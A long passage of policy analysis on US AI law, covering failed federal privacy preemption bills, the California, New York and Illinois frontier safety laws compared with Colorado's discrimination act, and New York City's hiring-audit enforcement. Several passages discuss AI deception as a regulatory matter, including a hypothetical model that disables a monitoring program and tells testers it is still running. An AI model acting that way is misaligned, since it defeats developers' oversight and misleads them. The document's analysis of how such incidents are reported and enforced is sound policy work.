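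Consumer groups were willing to accept preemption in exchange for a law this strong. In EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), 48 civil-rights, privacy and consumer organizations urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to bring the bill to a vote. A week later Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, objected that it would override California's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her objection a potential death knell for the bill. The House never voted on it.

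The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, praised Pelosi and asked for a federal floor. Californians for Consumer Privacy reminded her in *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) that almost 9.4 million Californians had voted for the state's privacy rights in 2020. This is good evidence that a consumer law can create defenders who resist preemption. But those defenders may not be able to count on consumer groups as allies, since dozens of national ones took the other side.

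The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have let individuals sue immediately. It had a Democratic sponsor in the Senate and a Republican one in the House, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would again have displaced state privacy laws, with many exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) notes that in some cases the bill promised people the remedies available under Illinois or California law. In June 2024 the committee's leaders removed the bill's protections against discrimination and its rules on algorithms, which moved it toward the Republican position. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, minutes before the session was due to begin.

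Accounts of the cancellation differ. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributes it to more than 50 civil liberties groups, which had asked the committee to postpone the vote and restore the civil-rights provisions. Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributes it to Republican opposition to private lawsuits. Republican opposition is the more likely cause. IAPP reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met the committee's Republicans the night before, without McMorris Rodgers, and that Scalise explained his objections to the bill. Dropping the civil-rights provisions still lost the bill supporters on the left, and it did not win over enough Republicans. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, had welcomed the 2022 bill but signed the groups' 2024 letter.

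Alvarez is partly right that industry caused the patchwork of state laws it complains about by opposing federal privacy bills that would have ended it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the cancellation as a chance to improve the bill's terms on preemption and private lawsuits, and asked for a law like those of Texas and Virginia. But California Democrats did at least as much to stop the 2022 bill.

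House Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It has no private right of action and would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The earlier bills were bipartisan and would have preempted a narrower class of state laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes Republicans complaining of a confusing patchwork and Democrats defending stronger state laws. The simpler explanation for the broader wording is that Republicans wrote this bill without Democrats, though the growing number of state laws may also have encouraged it. By September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan thought the chance of a comprehensive federal privacy law passing that year was "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026).

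### What privacy predicts for AI laws

Judging by the privacy record, states will probably keep passing consumer AI laws, and each new Congress will probably see another preemption bill fail over how strong the federal rule should be. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer quoted by Quinlan, attributes some of the past failures to lawmakers from California and other states who would not give up their own laws. As more states pass such laws, more members of Congress will have one to protect.

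State frontier AI laws would get less help from the privacy coalition. Only three states have such laws, which give ordinary residents no rights they would miss. Private lawsuits are also a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, since nobody has yet suffered an injury to sue over. Congress could therefore agree on a frontier bill without settling the dispute that helped stop the 2024 privacy bill. A bill that preempted both consumer and frontier AI laws would face opposition from the full privacy coalition, but one limited to frontier safety might not.

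### Where the comparison with AI fails

Catastrophic risk crosses state borders in a way that privacy violations and food labels mostly do not. If a model trained in Texas helped someone start a pandemic, California's safety law would not keep the pandemic out of California. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the economic principle that the most local government able to bear all of a policy's effects should set that policy. For catastrophic risk, that is at least a national government. This is a stronger argument for federal frontier rules than the patchwork of state laws is, but it does not justify stopping states from acting while there are no federal rules.

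Food manufacturers and carmakers wanted federal rules because state requirements were multiplying. Frontier developers face three similar, undemanding state laws, so conflicting rules give them less reason to accept a strict federal law in exchange for preemption. They may still want preemption to guard against what a fourth state might require. Because they are few and rich, they can also organize a lobbying campaign more easily than thousands of food producers can.

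The largest difference between AI and these earlier cases is speed. Electricity reached its first American homes in the 1880s, and Congress did not divide authority over the industry until 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Bullock thinks this kind of gradual adjustment is the only sensible way to allocate power over a new technology, but it may be too slow for frontier AI. In November 2025 he pointed out that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier. He suggested that two years might be a short enough term for a narrow preemption law, though Congress has already spent longer than that failing to pass the privacy bills.

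Congress can move faster after a disaster. Federal action on air traffic, nuclear power and medical devices followed accidents, and a serious accident involving a frontier model would probably have a similar effect, however many consumer laws the states had passed. In September 2026, Zweifel-Keegan listed catastrophic AI risk among the priorities that already left Congress little time for a privacy bill.

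## The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and what they took from discrimination statutes

Consumer laws could help frontier governance by giving legislators requirements to reuse, but most provisions of the three frontier safety laws have a better documented origin elsewhere, chiefly in AI companies' own safety policies and in an expert report that California's governor commissioned. The frontier laws do resemble, in outline, Colorado's original discrimination law, which came before all three. All four laws make companies plan for risk, assess it and tell the state when something goes wrong, and all four rely on the attorney general for enforcement.

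### What the three frontier laws require

California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws all set a training threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations and count any later fine-tuning toward it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws do not cover companies that only use a model or build on someone else's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York's RAISE Act.

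The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, and its thresholds for casualties and property damage are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The harm must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

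SB 53 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier framework and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

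Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one of them, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, can be reported before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it had led to death or injury.

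California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The final law omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, but it requires slightly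 more detail than California's. The New York State Senate's version of the amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor starting in January 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. It reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to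 decide whether the framework is strict enough.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

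### The comparison with Colorado's act

Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, but the drafters of all three frontier laws could have read the original. The table compares that original, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), with the final versions of the frontier laws.

| Provision | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
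| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Duty of reasonable care | On developers and deployers | None | None | None |
| Risk-management program | Deployers must have one | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework, from 2028 |
| Risk assessment | Deployers, at least yearly | Summaries published at release; internal-use summaries sent to the state | Same as California | Same as California |
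| Notice to the state | Attorney general, within 90 days | Emergency services office, within 15 days | New office in the financial regulator, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Credit for following recognized standards | Part of a legal defense | None, but the framework must address them | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
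| Whistleblower rules | None | Yes | None | Yes |
| Who sues | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum fine | Not set in the act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Colorado divided duties between developers and deployers because discrimination depends heavily on how a company uses a system. The vendor of a hiring program had to document the program's data, limitations and testing, and the employer used those documents to assess the program in its own workplace. The frontier laws have no deployer role. Most of the risks they address arise from the model's capabilities, and some arise while only the developer has the model.

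Colorado's rules for risk-management programs and California's rules for frontier frameworks also treat outside standards differently. Colorado required the program to be "reasonable" in light of outside guidance, such as the risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that discovered and fixed its own violation could defend itself in court by showing that it otherwise complied with recognized standards. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it incorporates such standards. Developers get no legal protection for following the standards, but they need it less because the law does not impose a general duty of care.

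California moved away from Colorado's system of notices while drafting SB 53. The bill author's statement in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes developers reporting incidents to the attorney general, as Colorado's act required. The final text requires them to report to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

The laws resemble each other most in enforcement. None of the four lets members of the public sue a developer for violating its safety duties, though California lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois let an agency fine large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file required ownership and contact information. California's Department of Justice planned to enforce an earlier version of SB 53 through its Consumer Protection Section, where it expected to need eight staff for the work. But states often give the attorney general the job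 of enforcing business regulations, so a legislature could have chosen this approach without Colorado's example.

### From a duty of care to a duty to keep promises

A duty of reasonable care can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, but a company may not know whether it has done enough until a court rules. Colorado reduced that uncertainty with a rebuttable presumption. A company that followed the act's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

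SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, came closest to placing a duty of care on frontier developers. According to the Senate's analysts, it would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, risk assessments and outside audits, all overseen by a new state board. It would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. That ban is close to a duty of care because someone other than the developer would ultimately have decided whether the risk was reasonable.

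SB 1047 probably did not take its reasonable care standard from Colorado's bill. Both bills went through their legislatures in 2024, and reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, so either bill's drafters could have used it independently.

In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom stressed that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology, according to the same analysts. He then convened the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 mentions due care only in its findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers exercising it. Developers cannot be fined for ignoring this finding, which New York's amendment repeats and Illinois's law omits.

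Instead of the duty of care, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. The developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 makes violations easier to prove because the attorney general can compare what a developer promised with what it did, without having to establish what a reasonable AI company would have done. But a developer can easily keep its promises if its plan is vague. It can also weaken the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Colorado's attorney general could have argued that a company's program was inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly, but California's would have a hard time doing that under SB 53.

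Negligence law still applies to frontier developers, because all three laws preserve existing legal duties and remedies. Someone injured by a model could sue, and might use a broken promise in the developer's published framework as evidence of negligence.

Industry complaints about vagueness continued after the duty of care was removed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group quoted in the Senate analysis, said that an amended version of SB 53 still defined catastrophic risk too broadly and ambiguously, and objected that companies would have to plan for speculative misuse. xAI made a similar complaint about the terms in Colorado's law.

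### SB 813 and independent verification

California considered giving frontier developers something like Colorado's presumption of reasonable care. An early version of SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on independent verification, would have applied such a presumption in lawsuits over AI models that a private organization had certified, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. Certification would have given developers some protection when people harmed by their models sued them. Colorado's presumption was narrower because it applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general.

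Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but the enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The law does not require any company to hire one. If a company hires one and someone later sues the company for harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

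The legislature also dropped a plan for a new state commission to designate the auditors. California Legislature's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes the commission. GovBuddy's summary still includes it, although the enacted text on the same page does not.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's law a "first-in-the-nation framework". Illinois had required audits two months earlier but had not set up a system to license auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California will approve auditors but will not require large developers to use them. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

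### Where the frontier provisions came from

Bills in New York and Illinois contain clear evidence of copying from California's SB 53. SB 53's findings list wildfire forecasting, a natural example for California, among the benefits of AI, and New York's amendment lists it too. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill with the same title as SB 315, proposed a public computing project called ILCompute, evidently modeled on SB 53's CalCompute. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that SB 315 followed the California and New York laws. Newsom had encouraged this by calling SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

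Nothing as specific connects the frontier laws to Colorado's. The closest match in wording is the definition of AI, but California's and Colorado's definitions both closely follow one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Like the OECD's definition but unlike Colorado's, California's also mentions that systems vary in their autonomy, so its drafters must have used some source other than Colorado's act.

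The best documented source is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. It recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, reporting of harmful incidents and thresholds that the state could update, and SB 53 contains all four. A finding in SB 53 repeats the report's statement that policymakers can "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices", as does New York's amendment. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, described SB 53 as implementing the report and went through its recommendations one by one.

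The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al.) mentions the duty of care in Colorado's law in a survey of state legislation, alongside Utah's chatbot disclosures, but its eight main principles do not include such a duty. The report draws lessons from older industries instead. For example, it argues for public disclosure by citing tobacco companies' suppression of independent research on their products. SB 53 therefore draws partly on the history of consumer protection, specifically the regulation of dangerous products rather than discrimination.

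These laws also drew heavily on the frontier frameworks that AI companies had already published voluntarily. According to a finding in SB 53, not all developers reported enough or did so consistently. SB 53 also adopts the frameworks' central idea, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic, which at the time of a February 2025 release required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Colorado's act had no equivalent because its duties depended on how a system was used, regardless of its capability.

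Employment law is the most likely source of the whistleblower rules. California put them in its Labor Code, referred to its general whistleblower statute and let employees use an existing state hotline. Illinois did much the same. Colorado's act could not have been the source because it contains no whistleblower provisions.

European law may have influenced both kinds of statute. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* compares Colorado's approach to the European Union's AI Act, which also places its heaviest duties on uses it considers high-risk. The European act regulates general-purpose models too, so it could explain some of the similarities between Colorado's law and SB 53. The evidence that the act influenced SB 53 is weaker than the evidence that the California report did, because the bill's author and sponsors cited the report directly.

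Drafters can also borrow from a law without citing it. By the summer of 2025, Colorado's own leaders were trying to delay or rewrite their law, so sponsors elsewhere had a good reason not to cite it. That could explain the missing citations, but not why the frontier laws lack the provisions most characteristic of Colorado's act, such as the duty of care and the division between developers and deployers.

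The ban on misleading statements about safety was more plausibly borrowed from consumer law. It resembles the general ban on deceptive business practices, which regulators have long used against companies that break their published privacy policies. This connection is inferred from how SB 53 works, and its sponsors did not state it.

Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* describes a bill requiring frontier developers and large chatbot providers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a public safety and child protection plan. SB 53 uses the same wording for its frontier frameworks, so the Illinois sponsor seems to have borrowed in the other direction, applying a frontier requirement to a consumer problem.

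### A biased hiring tool and a deceptive model

If Colorado's original act had taken effect, an employer with 300 staff that used software to rank job applicants would have had to assess the software for discrimination, review it every year and tell applicants about it before it affected a decision. The employer would also have had to give rejected applicants the main reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible.

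If an employer finds in its annual review that its hiring software unlawfully ranks older applicants lower, it has up to 90 days to notify the attorney general. If it also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to inform the attorney general and every other known customer, so one employer's discovery could protect applicants at many companies.

The act would still have missed some cases. Many employers with fewer than 50 staff did not have to do the assessment or the annual review, so they might never have found the problem. The act also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so an employer that sent a notice came close to admitting it had broken the law. Its lawyers would have had an incentive to call the disparity something else.

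Complying with SB 53 would not reveal the software's bias. The vendor is probably not a frontier developer, and even if it were, unfair rankings do not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. If the software ran on a frontier model, that model's developer would have to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but nobody would have to check how the software ranked applicants.

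Suppose a frontier developer is testing a model before release. The model switches off a monitoring program and then tells the testers that the program is still running. Colorado's act would not apply because the model has not made or influenced a decision about a consumer, and because the act did not restrict research and testing before release, except for testing under real-world conditions.

SB 53 excludes this kind of deception from its definition of a critical safety incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, because developers should be free to provoke bad behavior to study it. But a developer may therefore find strong evidence of deception and not have to file an incident report.

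If the model did the same thing while writing ordinary code for the developer's staff, the exclusion would not apply. The developer would have to report the behavior within 15 days of discovering it if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first and has an incentive to find no such increase. A test designed for something else, such as programming skill, would probably also fall outside the exclusion, though a developer could dispute what its test was designed to elicit.

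Even when the exclusion applies, the state or the public might learn of the result another way. If the developer used the test in its assessment of catastrophic risk, it would have to summarize that assessment when it released the model. If it kept the model for internal use, it would send the state a confidential summary. A safety employee could report the danger without losing legal protection. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the developer had responded as it promised in its framework.

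Neither Colorado's law nor California's works well when the company finds nothing. Colorado's deadlines started when a company discovered discrimination or received a credible report of it, and a rejected applicant might notice something wrong and complain. Members of the public can also report frontier incidents to the state, but they could hardly know that a model inside a laboratory had deceived its testers. California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the deception, so they may never begin if the model deceives the developer successfully.

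## New York City's hiring-audit law and the state offices that will oversee frontier developers

A frontier safety law depends on state officials who can tell whether a developer has kept its promises. Enforcing consumer AI laws might teach them how. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, provides the longest and best-measured record of such enforcement, and that record is not encouraging. The city had found one problem among a group of companies, but state auditors who rechecked the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

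### What employers did under Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6 (30 divided by 50). Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

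*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, measured what employers did in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list consisting mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

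The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The researchers called cases like these "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

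The published results also looked too good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) thought that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law relies mainly on publicity, but employers with the most biased software had the strongest reason not to publish their results. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a suit could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

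More audits appeared later, but not many. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports.

Frontier laws avoid part of this problem because they cover only a few companies, and New York will require large developers to register. Officials will therefore know who has to publish a framework. New York City had no such list of employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* includes the researchers' advice to define covered software by what it does and to collect the audits in one database.

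California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Developers make the first judgment about which incidents to report, so a low number would be as hard to interpret as the missing hiring audits.

### What the State Comptroller found

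In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A hotline operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

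Real complaints were very rare. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. Better call handling might not have produced many more. The city's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that used such a tool without the required audit or notice, but applicants who never got a notice probably do not know that a tool was used.

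The department looked beyond complaints once, when it reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. It found the companies through lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. All 32 companies had at least tried to comply, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

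The department had written a formal workbook for investigations and arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to advise on technical questions. Its reviewers did not follow the workbook or consult the technologists when they decided whether a company had violated the law. The Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative but that it rarely did, whereas *Null Compliance* had described it as unable to do so.

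The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including more use of the technologists. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

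DLA Piper advises employers on AI law, and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so both gain if employers expect tougher enforcement. But their accounts of the audit agree, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), whose authors represent employers, describes the same failures. The record is strong evidence that a legislature does not build skill merely by passing a consumer AI law. It is weaker evidence about state attorneys general, who have more lawyers and more experience suing large companies than a city consumer department.

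### The offices that will enforce the frontier laws

| Office | Frontier role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Sues large developers | Planned for eight staff under an earlier version of SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries | First annual report due 1 January 2027 |
| New York attorney general's AI unit | Sues large developers | Leader named in November; still hiring |
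| New York Department of Financial Services' AI office | Registers developers, receives incident reports, writes rules, imposes some fines | First full-time hire in September; registration open since 10 November |
| Illinois attorney general | Sues developers and receives incident reports | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois emergency agency | Receives incident reports | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

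Only California's law was in force during 2026, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under it. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies had until 16 November to recommend policies on mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

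New York has set up the most visible office. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce the state's consumer AI laws, including those on chatbots and fake intimate images. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the Economic Justice Division. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) adds that the unit will be part of that division and work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology.

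The second New York office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time employee is deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at an AI security company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT will publish annual reports on frontier safety and recommend changes to the law. Large developers will pay for state oversight through assessments, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026), so DIGIT should depend less on the state budget than the city's consumer department did.

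Neither Illinois authority appears to have announced a dedicated frontier team, and the outside audit, the state's most technical requirement, does not begin until 2028.

ASSET is the best evidence so far that consumer enforcement and frontier enforcement can share staff, because one team will handle both under a lawyer from the division that handles consumer cases. But New York created the unit six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, so the frontier law may have brought staff to consumer enforcement rather than the reverse. California planned a similar overlap by assigning its eight positions to the Consumer Protection Section.

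### Skills that carry over

Most of what an attorney general does in a consumer case would be useful against a frontier developer. Investigators demand internal documents and compare them with public claims. In September 2024, for example, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and Paxton's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

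A lawyer enforcing SB 53 would use much the same method, though on a harder subject, if a developer published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The lawyer would have to find out what the developer's tests had measured, what its staff knew and whether the public statement matched both.

State officials also learn how to supervise a company by enforcing settlements. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender accused of failing to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Earnest agreed to adopt written policies, test its models and report to the state. Officials enforcing such an agreement must read a company's account of its own risks and notice what is missing, as they would with a frontier developer's framework.

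Both settlements relied on existing laws. Texas used its law against deceptive business practices, and Massachusetts used consumer protection and fair lending law. Attorneys general could therefore acquire much of this skill even if their states had never passed a consumer AI law. New statutes may still lead to more cases and give these offices a reason to hire specialists.

The skill that regulators gain from consumer AI laws may also end up in an office that doesn't oversee frontier developers. Texas and Massachusetts have no frontier safety law. In California, the Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules in 2025 that require many businesses to assess the risks of using software for decisions such as hiring and lending. The agency's staff will get practice in judging these assessments, but SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The staff's experience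 will help only if they move to the attorney general's office or work with it, which is plausible because the attorney general can also demand the assessments.

Illinois has the same mismatch. Its Department of Human Rights is responsible for a law on AI in employment that took effect in January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that by June the department had postponed its rulemaking. Even a successful program would train staff who have no role under SB 315.

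States could get around some of this by working together. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson and Utah's Derek Brown, attorneys general from different parties, helped launch a joint AI task force. According to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*, Jackson said they were acting because Congress had not put basic protections in place. Both men stressed protecting children and families, so the task force is mainly a consumer project. But the offices could later use it to coordinate on frontier cases, and its members have already worked together in the campaign against the moratorium.

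### Skills that consumer cases do not teach

Checking a hiring audit mostly means checking arithmetic, data and the auditor's independence. The city's reviewers did that badly, but the task is well defined. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to get the model's best performance on related tasks, decide how much its help would add to what the person could find elsewhere, and judge whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. These evaluations have no accepted equivalent of the 0.8 ratio, and the three state laws let developers set their own capability thresholds.

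Overseeing frontier developers also requires more secrecy. Local Law 144 relies on publication, and most consumer enforcement ends in a public settlement, but SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes the Office of Emergency Services responsible for protecting developers' confidential risk summaries. A careless release could show a thief where a company's defenses are weak. The officials who read these summaries may need secure systems and perhaps background checks, which a chatbot case does not require.

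This also makes cooperation harder. Attorneys general can share consumer complaints fairly freely, but a confidential safety report needs a secure channel. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators. If that works, New York's choice to place DIGIT in its financial regulator will have given other states a secure channel for these reports, which experience with consumer AI laws could not have provided.

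Speed may matter most. Consumer investigations take months or years, whereas a developer's 24-hour alert about an imminent danger may need a response the same day. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that California's deadline lets the state mount a rapid emergency response. The state can do so only if someone who understands the report reads it at once and knows whom to call. New York City's experience with 311 shows that a usable reporting channel is not enough, since most test calls were sent to the wrong place.

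Other parts of government know more about receiving urgent reports than consumer agencies do. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a warning center around the clock. Since 2017, the New York Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. Its staff already know from financial supervision how to handle alarming, incomplete reports from reluctant companies. Neither agency has comparable experience with advanced AI models, so both will need to hire or borrow people who have it.

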